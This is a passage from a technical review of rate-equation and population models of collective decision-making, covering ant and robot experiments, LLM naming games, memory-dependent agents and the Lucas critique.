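A group's behavior can also differ from what the equations predict when every agent has the same number of contacts. Reina, Njougouo and colleagues (2023), in *Studying speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision-making*, simulated 500 agents choosing between two options. Agents voted for their current option at a rate proportional to that option's quality. The rule for changing opinion ranged from adopting the option with more votes, through copying one random vote, to nearly ignoring the votes. If every agent could hear every other, the equations correctly predicted when the group could end up with the worse option.

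The team then placed the agents on a ring, where each heard only its nearest neighbours, and used equations that account for how many contacts an agent has. With two or three neighbours on each side, the simulated groups reliably chose the better option over a much wider range of conditions than the equations predicted. The match improved with ten neighbours on each side. It also improved when the team randomly rewired a ring with six neighbours per agent while keeping six for each, so the number of contacts can't explain the error. Reina and colleagues suspect that the cause is poor mixing.

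A ring can help the better option win. Suppose A has quality 1 and B has quality 0.9, and agents always adopt the option with more votes. In a well-mixed group, A wins only if it starts with more than 47% of the agents. On a ring with two neighbours on each side, A can win with just three supporters in a row. A B-supporter next to them has two neighbours for A and at most two for B. A's supporters vote slightly more often, so the agent switches, and the block grows until it covers the ring. With ten neighbours on each side, a solid block would need eleven supporters in a row, which is unlikely to arise by chance when few agents start at A.

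An experimenter who compared such a ring with the well-mixed equation might conclude that the agents had learned to choose well, when their success came from how they were arranged.

### Language models that agree on a name

Chance can also decide what a group of language models agrees on. In a naming game, randomly paired agents each propose a name for the same thing and adjust to what they hear, so a shared name may emerge. Tanaka (2026) used a one-way version in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, with copies of either OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) or Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

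Each interaction pairs a randomly chosen speaker and listener. The speaker gives a name, and the listener adds it to its memory. Each agent's prompt lists the allowed names in shuffled order, along with up to ten names the agent heard most recently. In the main tests, the names are meaningless five-letter strings. There is no reward and no correct answer.

The models' weights never change, but the names an agent remembers affect what it proposes next, which is a form of in-context learning. The probability of each answer to a given prompt still stays the same, so an agent follows a fixed rule if the modeller counts its memory as part of its state.

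Tanaka's mathematical model replaces the memory with a set of probabilities, one for each name. The speaker draws a name from its own probabilities, and the listener then moves its probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that name. If α = 1, the listener copies the name outright, as in the recruitment example with s = 0. If agents could transmit their full probabilities, a group that started with equal probabilities for every name would keep them forever. Because agents send only one sampled name, the speaker's arbitrary choice makes the listener more likely to use that name later, and the group drifts towards consensus.

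Let C be the chance that two names drawn from the group's average probabilities match, so that C = 1 at consensus. If each message contains m names, the mean-field approximation gives

dC/dt = α²(1 − C)/(mN²),

where t counts interactions. The number of interactions needed for consensus therefore grows as N², and the number per agent grows as N, just as the consensus time did in the recruitment example.

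The formula assumes that all agents hold similar probabilities. When α = 1 and agents copy, their probabilities are not similar, and in the exact calculation 1 − C shrinks about twice as fast as the formula predicts. In Tanaka's simulations, it also shrank faster than predicted for large α, but slightly slower for small α.

The language-model experiments used groups of 2 to 32 agents, with three names and five trials for each size. Early movement towards consensus slowed roughly as 1/N², and the number of interactions needed to reach it grew roughly as N². One fitted value of α for each model described all its group sizes. The consensus times are less certain for larger groups because Tanaka averaged only runs that ended in consensus after 30 interactions per agent. Leaving out slower runs would make large groups look faster than they are.

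A slight preference for one name changes what happens in large groups. Suppose that a small bias h multiplies the odds of a speaker choosing the first name by e^h. From an even start, Tanaka's approximation for the probability that this name wins is

1/(1 + e^(−Γ)), with Γ = mNh/α.

Chance dominates when Γ is much smaller than 1, and bias dominates when Γ is much larger. The crossover comes at a group size of about α/(mh), which is 50 agents if, for example, h = 0.01, α = 0.5 and each message contains one name. With these values, the favoured name wins 54% of the time in a group of 8 and practically always in a group of 800. A rate equation with the same bias predicts that the favoured name wins every time at both sizes.

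Groups of GPT-4o agents showed this pattern when choosing between the names "Dog" and "Cat". With 8 agents the winner varied from run to run, while with 800 it was consistently "Cat". A user who saw only one small group agree on "Dog" could easily mistake a chance result for a preference. Tanaka also notes that agreement alone is not evidence of collective reasoning. For a given bias, faster adaptation makes the outcome more random because each sampled name moves the listener further. Agents that learn from small samples face similar noise.

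De Marzo, Castellano and García found that group size could prevent agreement altogether. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) describes their result and reanalyses it. Their agents saw a list of everyone's opinions, where Tanaka's heard one partner at a time. If M is the majority's share minus the minority's, an agent adopts the majority opinion with probability

P = ½[1 + tanh(βM)].

The constant β measures how strongly the majority attracts the agent. A small majority grows only if β is greater than 1. But β falls as the list gets longer, and it drops below 1 above a critical group size. A group larger than this that starts near an even split fails to agree.

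*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* attributes the size limit to perception. In its tests, slight majorities became harder for agents to read as the list grew, but agents always followed a majority of 75% to 25%, however long the list was. The formula is therefore incomplete, because for β = 1 it gives only a 73% probability of following that majority (M = 0.5). If the reanalysis is right, a group above the critical size could still reach consensus once it had a clear majority.

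Group size changes how individual agents respond in only one of the two experiments. Tanaka's agents receive the same kind of prompt whether the group has 8 members or 800, so adding agents reduces the noise without changing the rule each agent follows. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, each new member lengthens every agent's prompt and weakens the agents' response to a given majority. An equation fitted to a small group can therefore wrongly predict consensus in a large one, even though no agent's weights have changed.

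## What it means for a rule to change, and why fitted rates then mislead

De Marzo and colleagues' agents behaved differently when they saw longer lists of opinions, but the rule that turned a prompt into an answer stayed the same. A change in behaviour therefore does not by itself show that an agent is adaptive. A modeller needs to know whether to change the head counts, the constants in the transition rates, or the list of states to match the new behaviour.

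### Three kinds of change

When a scout bee meets a dancer and starts dancing for site A, its behavior changes considerably. In the honeybee equations, this is a change of state. One bee moves from the uncommitted pool u to x, while the recruitment rate and the strength of the stop signals stay the same. Another uncommitted scout that meets as many dancers is as likely to join them as the first was. Population models were built to count such changes and can do so without modification.

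A change of parameters alters the chance itself. Biologists often describe an ant's readiness for a task by a threshold, the strength of stimulus at which the ant is as likely as not to respond. Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg (1998), in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, let this threshold vary with experience. An ant with threshold θ responds to a stimulus of strength z with probability

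z²/(z² + θ²).

If the ant spends a fraction f of its time on the task, the threshold changes at the rate

dθ/dt = φ(1 − f) − ξ f,

where ξ is the speed of learning and φ the speed of forgetting. With the values in their main simulation, ξ = 10 and φ = 1, the threshold falls whenever the ant spends more than 1/11 of its time on the task, and otherwise it rises. A fall makes the ant more likely to take up the task again, so small differences grow. Five identical simulated ants with two tasks all started with thresholds of 500. Three became specialists in one task and two in the other. An ant whose threshold has dropped from 500 to 100 responds to a stimulus of 100 half the time, up from 4%.

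The number of ants at each task no longer determines what happens next, because it also matters whether the idle ants are specialists. The model therefore needs extra variables, ten thresholds for five ants. An earlier version with fixed thresholds agreed well with experiments, but Theraulaz and colleagues consider such models valid only over periods short enough to treat thresholds as constant.

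The remaining possibility is that members adopt a strategy the modeller did not list. Suppose that some robots in a direct-switching swarm start to drop their opinion when they hear the rival one. The model has no uncommitted state, so a robot that leaves A must go to B. Adjusting the constants cannot fix this, because with only two states the direct-switching equation is quadratic in x and has at most one stable mixture. Cross-inhibition can have two, one with a majority for each option. This example is hypothetical, since the designers programmed both rules in Zakir and colleagues' experiments.

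The modeller could add a state called "other" to count the agents whose behaviour is no longer on the list, but the model would still lack the rates at which they return and their influence on the rest. Once someone has observed and measured the new strategy, the modeller can give it its own state and the model works again. But nobody can fit a rate for a behaviour that has not yet occurred. Lerman and colleagues take their finite list of states from the robots' control program, which specifies in advance what a robot can do. When agents can invent behaviour, the modeller can list only what they have done so far.

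Whether a change counts as one of state or of parameters depends partly on the modeller. A modeller could treat an ant's threshold as part of its state, like the names remembered by Tanaka's language models, and the rule for updating the threshold would then be the fixed rule. This only works if the modeller knows how experience changes the threshold.

### Ants learn too

Experiments on ants don't support a division between insects with fixed rules and learning programs with adaptive ones. *Individual Experience Alone Can Generate Lasting Division of Labor in Ants* (Ravary, Lecoutey and colleagues, 2007) reports the clearest of these experiments. It used *Cerapachys biroi*, an ant that reproduces without mating and whose workers emerge in batches every 34 days. The workers in each of the four colonies were therefore the same age, similar in size and almost genetically identical, which left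 experience as the main difference between them.

Lecoutey's (2009) thesis, *Différenciation sociale et sa régulation au sein d'un clone*, also presents the experiment. In two training sessions a day, 125 ants found prey every time they went out to search, and 130 never found any. After seven sessions, the unsuccessful ants were taking significantly longer to leave the nest. The team then let all the ants search freely and observed them from 18 to 32 days after training. The ants that had found prey still explored more, while those that had always failed rested closer to the brood and did more of the brood care.

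A single rate of leaving the nest, measured for the whole colony in the first session, would soon have been wrong for about half the ants. Success may not be the only cause of the change, because the unsuccessful ants also spent more time in the nest, where contact with the brood may have made them readier to nurse.

The result supports the idea that thresholds change, but not quite the equation above, in which a threshold falls whenever an ant performs the task, whether or not it succeeds. Both of Ravary and colleagues' groups searched for food, and only the successful one stayed keen. In a laboratory study of another ant, *Practice makes perfect?* also found that experienced foragers were more active and more successful. However, the ants determined how much experience they got, so the keenest or most able may simply have gone out more often.

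Theraulaz and colleagues proposed a test to distinguish changing thresholds from fixed ones, in which all the specialists in one task are removed and later returned. In their simulation of 100 ants, the remaining ants took over the task if the specialists were away for more than 1,700 time units. If the absence exceeded 3,700 time units, the replacements tended to keep the task even after the specialists returned. With fixed thresholds, the remaining ants could still take over the task, but they would not keep it once the specialists were back.

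Results from a queenless ant species are mixed. *Individual experience influences reconstruction of division of labour under colony disturbance* followed workers that had switched tasks and then rejoined a colony. Most foragers that had reverted to nursing kept nursing, as reinforcement would predict. But most workers that had started foraging early also went back to nursing. Either foraging experience had no lasting effect, or the colony's need for nurses outweighed it.

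Whole colonies also improve with practice. In *Improvement in collective performance with experience in ants*, Langridge, Franks and Sendova-Franks (2004) made colonies of the rock ant *Leptothorax albipennis* move nest repeatedly. The moves got faster, and the team ruled out a coincidental change in development and a general rise in arousal as causes. The colonies lost the gain if too much time passed between moves, but kept it for longer if they had moved several times. The improvement may lie partly in how the ants interact. In *How experienced individuals contribute to an improvement in collective performance in ants*, Langridge, Sendova-Franks and Franks later recorded individually marked workers during repeated moves to trace its source.

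Mitrus (2015) found a more limited effect in a related species. Some colonies had to move ten times in about three months and others only twice, in early May and late July. Both groups became faster overall, so the season may have contributed as well as practice. The phase in which ants carry their nestmates to the new site took as long as before. A model of these colonies would need new rates for the earlier phases but could keep its rate for transport.

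Models with fixed rules may have done well on insects partly because the experiments were short. Biro and colleagues (2016) note that studies of animal groups typically look at a single performance or a brief period and largely neglect learning. Ravary and colleagues' ants took three and a half days to diverge, but a colony can choose a branch of a bridge much sooner. The same ant can therefore count as a fixed-rule agent in a model of one afternoon and as an adaptive agent in a model of one month.

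### Why a good fit does not carry over

A modeller fits the rates to a group with one particular history. The rates of adaptive agents depend on their history, and new conditions give them a different one. Rates fitted under the old conditions may therefore be wrong under the new ones, however well they matched the original data.

The second premise does not apply equally to every part of a rate. The rate at which a robot encounters objects stays the same unless the robot learns to move differently. Learning can more easily change the chance that the robot responds to them. The third premise can also fail. If the new conditions give agents much the same experience as before, or if the agents have finished learning, the old rates may still work. A good fit therefore does not guarantee accurate predictions under new conditions, but we cannot tell from this argument how large the error will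 be.

New conditions need not involve any outside intervention. The passage of time is enough, because the agents are more experienced at the end of a run than at the beginning. The recruitment example shows how misleading this can be. Its equation was dx/dt = s x (1 − x), with s = 0.1 per minute and 10% of agents at A at the start. Now suppose that agents at B gradually learn to ignore A's recruiters, so that A's advantage declines as

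s(t) = 0.1 e^(−t/20),

with t in minutes. The odds that an agent is at A grow by the exponential of the total advantage up to time t, which is now 2(1 − e^(−t/20)). Therefore

x(t)/(1 − x(t)) = (1/9) exp[2(1 − e^(−t/20))].

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them on a real group.

| Time | Share at A, constant s | Share at A, declining s |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 15.5% | 14.7% |
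| 10 minutes | 23% | 20% |
| 20 minutes | 45% | 28% |
| 44 minutes | 90% | 40% |
| Long run | 100% | 45% |

After five minutes, the two groups differ by less than one percentage point, which is less than the variation from chance alone. In groups of 100, the standard deviation between runs is about 2.6 points even when B never recruits, the case with the least scatter. An experimenter would have to average about 50 runs to detect the difference with any confidence.

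Fitting a constant s to the learning group's first five minutes would give 0.088 per minute. The fitted curve would match those data but predict 90% at A after about 50 minutes, when the actual share would be 41%. A would never gain a majority. The error is this large because the agents learn about as fast as they recruit. If s took 20 hours to decline instead of 20 minutes, the takeover would be nearly complete before learning made much difference.

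Refitting more often would make the problem harder to notice but wouldn't solve it. After 20 minutes, s is 0.037, and a modeller using that value would forecast that A will reach 90% in another 85 minutes. Each new fit would give good forecasts for the next few minutes but would still predict that A eventually takes over completely, because any constant positive s leads to that outcome.

### The Lucas critique and what may stay constant

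The economist Robert Lucas gave this argument its general form in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists had estimated from past data how households and firms respond to incomes, prices and taxes, then used the estimates to simulate policies that no government had tried. Lucas objected that the estimates describe decision rules, which people choose to suit the conditions they expect. A new policy changes those conditions, so people change their rules and the estimates no longer hold.

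Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods. He attributed part of this success to forecasters repeatedly adjusting their equations after recent errors, much like the modeller who keeps refitting s. This works while parameters drift slowly, but good short-term forecasts are no evidence that a simulation of a new policy will be right.

The error can be large. One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that invest. Firms have more reason to invest now if they expect the credit to disappear than if they expect it to last. With his figures, a frequent but temporary credit has about seven times the immediate effect of one that firms believe is permanent, so an estimate made under one expectation would be badly wrong under the other.

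Lucas's conclusion does not require agents to anticipate the future. The people in his models choose the best rule for the future they expect, but Ravary and colleagues' ants only had to respond to what they had already experienced. Agents that react to forecasts raise additional difficulties.

One reply is to look for deeper parameters, such as goals or learning rates, that stay the same when the fitted rates change. Lucas's own work contains an example. A producer who sees the price of its goods rise can't tell at once whether its own market has improved or all prices are rising. Only an improvement in its own market is a reason to produce more. The producer therefore responds to only a fraction of an unexpected rise,

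R/(R + G),

where R is the variance of prices between markets and G is the variance of the general price level. If R and G are equal, the fraction is one half. If a new policy makes G four times as large, it drops to one fifth. An economist who had measured only the response would be caught out. Lucas expected R not to vary systematically with such policies, and he expected producers' willingness to shift production over time to be fairly stable too. Someone who knew these quantities and the new value of G could predict the new response.

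The recruitment example has a similar solution if its agents learn from encounters. Suppose that A's advantage declines each time B's supporters meet a recruiter from A, and that all agents have roughly the same experience. Then

ds/dt = −k x s,

where k is a learning rate. Dividing this by the equation for dx/dt gives ds/dx = −k/(1 − x), and the takeover stalls when

1 − x = (1 − x₀) e^(−0.1/k).

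With k = 0.2 per minute, a group that starts with 10% at A again stalls at about 45%. An experimenter who recorded only the final shares of such groups could not distinguish this rule from a decline that depends on time alone. If the group starts with 40% at A, however, the time-based formula predicts a final share of 83% and the encounter-based formula predicts 64%, because agents that meet more recruiters learn to ignore them sooner. Since k is the same for both starting points, a modeller who knew its value and knew that agents learn from encounters would predict both final shares correctly.

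But even a learning rate may depend on experience. Langridge and colleagues' colonies kept their improvement for longer after more repetitions, so a model with a constant rate of forgetting would not fit them. Economists raised a related objection to Lucas's programme. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* cites an argument by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the method Lucas and Thomas Sargent proposed for evaluating policies is itself open to the Lucas critique. Deeper parameters can extend a model to conditions in which the fitted rates would fail, but modellers must test whether those parameters stay constant there. The parameters also describe how agents adjust behaviour that the model already includes, so knowing k would not reveal that some agents were about to become uncommitted.

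## Memoryless rates and agents that remember

If a modeller knows how experience changes an agent, the agent's state can include that experience, as with the ants' thresholds in the previous section. The rule then stays fixed, and the model can work as before unless it needs too many states. For language models that remember their last five encounters in a simple game, 1,365 states are enough, but remembering twenty encounters requires about 1.5 trillion.

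### How much of the past matters

A robot with a constant chance per second of letting go of a stick follows a Markov process, because its next step depends only on its present state. In a semi-Markov process, the next step also depends on how long the robot has been in that state, as when it always lets go after 20 seconds.

A history-dependent process depends on earlier states or events as well as the current state. In *A Model of Adaptation in Collaborative Multi-Agent Systems*, Lerman calls a process that depends on the last m states a generalised Markov process of order m. The example is a robot that remembers how many sticks and other robots it has recently seen and uses those numbers to set its chance of letting go of a stick.

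An observer can distinguish these cases by comparing agents that are in the same state but have different pasts. If robots that have held on for 5 seconds and for 15 seconds let go at the same rate, the time spent holding on does not affect the rate. However, differences between robots can look like an effect of time. Suppose that half the robots let go at a rate of 0.1 per second and the other half at 0.02. All of them are memoryless, but after 20 seconds most of those still holding on have the lower rate, so the average rate has fallen from 0.06 to 0.033. To rule this out, the observer has to follow the same robots through several sticks.

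### Making memory part of the state

Modellers usually fix this by enlarging the state until it contains everything from the past that affects the next step. For the robot with a 20-second wait, they can divide gripping into K stages, with the robot moving from each stage to the next at a constant rate of K/20 per second. Each stage is memoryless, but the total time averages 20 seconds with a standard deviation of 20/√K. The standard deviation is 20 seconds with one stage and 2 seconds with 100. With 100 stages, however, the model has to track the number of robots in each stage instead of a single count of gripping robots.

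Adding memory to the state also makes the process Markov again when an agent remembers its last H encounters. Each new encounter adds a record and pushes out the oldest, so the new memory depends only on the old memory and the latest encounter. But if an encounter can leave any of c different records, there are c^H possible full memories, and remembering one more encounter multiplies that number by c.

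### Robots with a rolling memory window

Averaging over memories can avoid this growth. Lerman and Galstyan (2003), in *Agent memory and adaptation in multi-agent systems*, modelled agents that use their memories to estimate the state of the whole group, and applied the model to an electronic marketplace where agents form coalitions. The agents remember the sizes of the coalitions they have met and use them to estimate the average size. While there are many small coalitions, agents prefer to join them, because large coalitions have to grow from small ones.

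Lerman gives the general equations. Let h be one possible memory, p(h) the probability that an agent has it, and W(n|n′; h) the rate at which an agent with that memory moves from state n′ to state n. The generalised master equation is

dp(n)/dt = Σ_h Σ_n′ [W(n|n′; h) p(n′|h) − W(n′|n; h) p(n|h)] p(h).

The difference from the ordinary master equation is the sum over memories, each with its own rates. The rate equation for the average number of agents N_n in state n is

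dN_n/dt = Σ_n′ [⟨W(n|n′)⟩ N_n′ − ⟨W(n′|n)⟩ N_n],

where ⟨W⟩ = Σ_h W(h) p(h) is the rate averaged over all memories.

The second equation has only one variable per action, but it also approximates by using the same distribution of memories for agents in every state. This amounts to assuming that what an agent remembers is unrelated to what it is doing, which is rarely true when agents choose their actions by consulting their memories. Whether the approximation causes an error depends on the rule.

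Lerman, Jones and colleagues, in *Analysis of Dynamic Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems*, tested two rules for deciding which colour of puck to collect, using 20 simulated robots in an arena with 50 red and green pucks. Each robot collected one colour at a time. Every 2 metres, or about every 10 seconds, it recorded the pucks in view and decided whether to switch to the other colour. The aim was for the share of robots collecting red pucks to match the share of pucks that were red.

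Under the simpler rule, a robot that collects green pucks switches to red with a probability equal to the red share of the pucks it remembers. A robot that collects red pucks switches to green with a probability equal to the green share. If a robot remembers 30% red pucks, it therefore has a 30% chance of collecting red after the decision, whichever colour it was collecting before. With p for the share of robots collecting red and m for the average red share in their memories, this gives

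dp/dt = ε(m − p),

where ε is the rate of decisions, 0.1 per second. Because the robot's present colour has no effect on the outcome of its next decision, averaging over memories introduces no error in p. The robots do not influence each other either, so the mean-field approximation is also exact.

The experimenters began with 30% red pucks, then suddenly raised the share to 80% and later lowered it to 50%. The predicted curves closely matched the average of ten runs, with every constant taken from the robots' speed, field of view and surroundings. Longer memories slowed the response, as predicted. If a robot remembers 50 pucks and sees about two at a time, its memory covers about four minutes, so old pucks keep affecting its choices for that long after a change.

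Under the other rule, robots also remembered which colours other robots were collecting. In the linear version of this rule, a robot switched to red only if red made up a larger share of the pucks it remembered than of the robots it remembered, and its chance of switching grew with the difference. The rate of change of p depends on the average of p over the memory window, so the equation has a delay. After a rise in the number of red pucks, robots keep switching to red even when enough have already done so, because they still remember when too few robots were collecting red. The share of robots collecting red overshoots and can swing back and forth before settling at the right value.

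Both the simulations and the equations showed these swings, but the model's memory window had to be fitted to match the simulations. For robots that remembered 10, 50 and 100 objects, the fitted windows were 2, 8 and 16 observations. Lerman and colleagues suggest that part of the difference arose because robots saw about two objects at a time. Successive views also overlapped, since robots could see 5 metres ahead but moved only 2 metres between observations, so ten sightings might include the same object several times. The researchers thought more detailed experiments were needed to settle the matter. The test therefore supports the predicted form of the swings more strongly than it supports the method of calculating memory length from the robots' program.

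Memory causes no such delay when the remembered quantity stays constant. In Lerman's stick-pulling model, robots choose how long to hold on to a stick based on the numbers of sticks and robots they remember. Both numbers stay constant, so the length of the memory does not affect the average behaviour. Nobody had tested this adaptive version on robots.

### Language models that are unbiased until they remember something

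The averaged equations work best when an agent's memory is an estimate of something outside the agent. In a naming game, agents instead remember what others have said, and their replies become part of the others' memories. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied such a game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama.

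In each encounter, two randomly paired agents each choose a letter. Each agent gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 otherwise. An agent's prompt lists the letters both sides chose in its last five encounters and the resulting scores, but does not mention the larger group. Groups of 24 agents choosing from ten letters reached agreement with all four models, and with three of the models they did so within about 15 rounds.

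When agents could choose only Q or M, those with no memories showed no significant preference, but groups agreed on M more often than on Q. In Llama 3.1, the bias first appeared at an agent's third encounter. Before then, an agent almost always repeated a letter that had matched and otherwise adopted its partner's letter. An agent that had chosen Q and heard M, then chosen M and heard Q, went on to choose M 55% of the time. After the same two encounters in the opposite order, an agent chose M 85% of the time.

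Swapping the letters Q and M turns one of these memories into the other, so the two percentages would add up to 100% if the model treated the letters alike. They add up to 140%. Testing the model with an empty memory cannot reveal this bias, because that test covers only one of the states an agent can be in.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, asked several models whether they were playing against one opponent or a population, and every response was one opponent. If agents had acted on this answer by keeping the first letter that worked, different pairs would have settled on different letters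 and the group would not have agreed. Some Llama 3.1 groups also switched from a letter they had all been using to the other, which would be strange if they were reproducing a known game that ends in agreement.

This dispute affects what we can conclude about language models from the experiment, but it matters less for the equations. A population model needs the probability of each answer given each memory, whether or not that probability reflects something in the language model's training data.

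### A rate equation with 1,365 memory states

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured these probabilities and used them to build a rate equation. They limited the choice to two words, such as "her" and "his", and again let agents remember five encounters. An encounter leaves one of four records, because the agent and its partner can each say either word. An agent has one possible memory before its first encounter, 4 after one encounter, 16 after two, and so on. The total is

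1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = (4^6 − 1)/3 = 1,365.

For each memory, the team gave the language model the corresponding prompt and read off the scores it assigned to the two words at the point where its answer begins. If these scores are w₁ and w₂, the model says the first word with probability

q = e^(w₁/T)/[e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T)].

The temperature T, which controls how random the choice is, was 0.5. The prompt required the answer before the reasons, so the choice depended only on the prompt. The resulting table is the agent's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

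To check the table, the team had Microsoft's Phi-4 answer freely 1,000 times for each of the 64 possible memories of three encounters. The answer frequencies differed significantly from the table in four cases, about as many as would be expected by chance at the 5% level.

Let x_k be the fraction of agents with memory k, and let one unit of time be one encounter per agent on average. The rate equation is

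dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term removes agents from memory k when they have a new encounter, and the double sum adds the agents that arrive there.

The double sum simplifies because an agent records only what its partner said, not what its partner remembered. Let Q = Σ_j x_j q(j) be the probability that a randomly chosen agent says the first word. An agent with memory i then gains one of the four records with probabilities

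q(i)Q, q(i)(1 − Q), [1 − q(i)]Q and [1 − q(i)](1 − Q).

The rest of the group affects the agent only through Q. The equation can therefore be accurate even if most of the 1,365 possible memories are held by few agents or none, as long as the group is large enough to keep Q close to its predicted value.

If all agents remember only one word, and the model then repeats that word with near certainty, the group stays in agreement. To test whether agreement is stable, the team considered a tiny fraction of agents with other memories. They kept only the terms proportional to that fraction, which leaves linear equations whose solutions grow or shrink as e^(λt). If the largest λ is negative, the group returns to agreement, and if it is positive, the disturbance grows. Three of the 44 combinations of model and word pair show the possible outcomes:

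| Model and words | λ when all say the first word | λ when all say the second word | Stable agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, "her" or "his" | −0.77 | −0.62 | On either word |
| Llama 3.1, "American" or "Mexican" | 0.30 | −0.29 | On "Mexican" only |
| Llama 3.1, "less" or "more" | 0.21 | 0.17 | On neither |

In a Llama 3.1 group that has agreed on "American", a small disturbance doubles in about 2.3 encounters per agent. This growth could explain how Llama 3.1 groups can abandon an agreed word without outside pressure.

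For all 22 combinations with GPT-4o or Phi-4, agreement on either word is stable. The equation still predicts a single winner, because every agent starts with an empty memory and the equation allows only one path from there. A small group can end up with the other word if chance moves it far enough off this path early.

The team then simulated groups of different sizes, with agents drawing their words from the measured tables. The word that the equation favours won more often as groups grew, and above a critical size it won every run that ended in agreement. The critical size was 2 for Llama 3.1 choosing between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Alibaba's Qwen QwQ-32B choosing between "Black" and "White". In Tanaka's naming game, too, a slight preference decided the outcome only in large groups, but that preference was the same at every encounter, while these agents' preferences can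 change with memory. For example, a single Llama 3.1 agent without memories prefers "straight" to "gay", yet groups of six or more tend to agree on "gay".

Some groups did not agree within the limit of 1,000 rounds. Large Llama 3.1 groups often kept using both words when they had to choose between "less" and "more" or between "old" and "young". The stability analysis explains the result for "less" and "more", since agreement on either word is unstable. For the other pair, agreement on "young" is unstable, but λ for "old" is almost exactly zero, so the linear equations do not determine whether agreement on it is stable. Numerical solutions of the full rate equation also gave lasting mixtures for both pairs. Small groups did agree, presumably because random swings were large enough to carry them to one word.

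Most of this evidence compares the rate equation with simulations that use the same table, so it tests the mean-field approximation but not the table. For three combinations of model and words, the team also ran groups in which the language model generated every answer. These groups chose the favoured word about as often as the simulated ones, though each point rested on only 20 or 50 runs. Within these limits, the result is encouraging for population models. The agents react to one another and change their behaviour with experience, but a rate equation predicts the outcome in large groups because the memory is short and the modeller can measure the response to every possible memory.

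The method quickly becomes impractical as memory grows. There are (4^11 − 1)/3, or about 1.4 million, possible memories of up to ten encounters, and about 1.5 trillion of up to twenty. Adding words also increases the number of memories. With ten letters and a memory of five encounters, as in the earlier experiment, there are about 10 billion full memories, and the team would have had to prompt the model with each of them.

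### When memories can be merged

A modeller can reduce the number of states by merging, or lumping, memories that have the same effect. Suppose an agent remembers a sequence of 20 labels, and there are three kinds of label. There are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences. If only the number of labels of each kind matters, these reduce to 22 × 21/2 = 231 compositions, which is few enough for a rate equation.

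Merging memories into classes introduces no error if agents whose memories are in the same class choose each action with the same probability and have the same probability of moving to each of the other classes after their next encounter. In Banisch and Lima's three-agent example, the count of agents at A failed a similar test because the group's next step depended on which agents were at A.

Llama 3.1 fails the first condition in the naming game. The two memories that led it to choose M 55% and 85% of the time contain the same two encounters and differ only in their order. Ignoring order would reduce the 1,024 full memories of five encounters to 56 classes, but it would also average away differences of this size. A modeller who has measured the full table can check how much the probabilities vary within each class before merging it. For longer memories, the full table is too large to measure,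 so the modeller has to test a sample and hope it is representative.

The second condition can fail even if an agent ignores order. In a rolling window, each new label pushes out the oldest one, and the composition does not show which kind that is. Suppose an agent remembers ten labels of kind A and ten of kind B. The next ten encounters will remove only As if the As came first, and only Bs if the Bs came first.

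Assuming that the oldest label is equally likely to be any of the 20 causes little error while the mix of labels in the group stays constant. When the group is shifting from A to B, the oldest labels are As more often than this assumes, so the model updates the memories too slowly. It is therefore least accurate during the change it is supposed to predict. The model's memory compositions would be exact if agents discarded a random label instead of the oldest.

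### Memory that no short window captures

One extra variable is sometimes enough to describe agents affected by events too old for any short window to include. In the voter model, each agent copies the opinion of another agent chosen at random, as in the recruitment example with a = b. In *Decelerating Microdynamics Can Accelerate Macrodynamics in the Voter Model*, Stark, Tessone and Schweitzer (2008) made agents more reluctant to switch the longer they had held their opinion. This reluctance could nevertheless make groups reach consensus sooner.

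A simplified version shows why. Suppose that agents that switched recently copy at rate a and that all others have stopped copying. If the fractions of recent switchers among the supporters of A and B are φ_A and φ_B, then

dx/dt = a(φ_B − φ_A) x(1 − x).

This is the equation from the recruitment example, with s = a(φ_B − φ_A). Supporters of the majority meet fewer opponents, so they have usually held their opinion for longer. If A has the majority, φ_A therefore tends to be smaller than φ_B, and A gains further support even though neither side is better at recruiting. A model without ages would predict no change in the average. Reluctance can also protect a minority, so consensus comes sooner only if the majority's advantage outweighs that protection. Either way, the modeller can restore the Markov property by counting the agents of each opinion and age.

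A single variable can also represent a memory that fades at a constant rate. Let r(t) be the reward from an action at time t, and let q be the total of past rewards, each weighted by e^(−age/T). Then

dq/dt = r − q/T.

All past rewards have some effect on q, but the agent's future depends only on the present value of q and on later rewards. This is because the effect of every reward shrinks by the same factor in the same time, whatever the reward's age.

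*Scale-free memory model for multiagent reinforcement learning* (Lubashevsky and Kanemoto, 2009) argues that human memory does not fade exponentially. To most people, yesterday and a week ago seem far apart, but a month and a day ago seems much like a month and a week ago. A power law reproduces this. If an event's weight falls as 1/√age, yesterday's event counts 2.6 times as much as one from a week ago, but a month later the ratio is only about 1.1. Exponential fading would keep the ratio constant.

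With a power law, the present total no longer determines the future, because recent rewards will fade faster than old ones and the total does not show how much each contributes. The derivative dq/dt gives way to a fractional derivative,

[1/Γ(1 − γ)] ∫ (dq/dt′) (t − t′)^(−γ) dt′,

which adds up all rates of change since the agent began, with more weight on recent ones. Here Γ is the gamma function, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the memory fades. The modeller can't start the equation from the agents' condition today. The calculation has to begin when the agents first gained experience.

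The form of the memory can decide whether behaviour settles down. Lubashevsky and Kanemoto analysed two and three agents that learn to play rock-paper-scissors, with a small reward ε for making the same choice. Using the three actions equally is unstable if

γ > (2/π) arctan(√3/ε).

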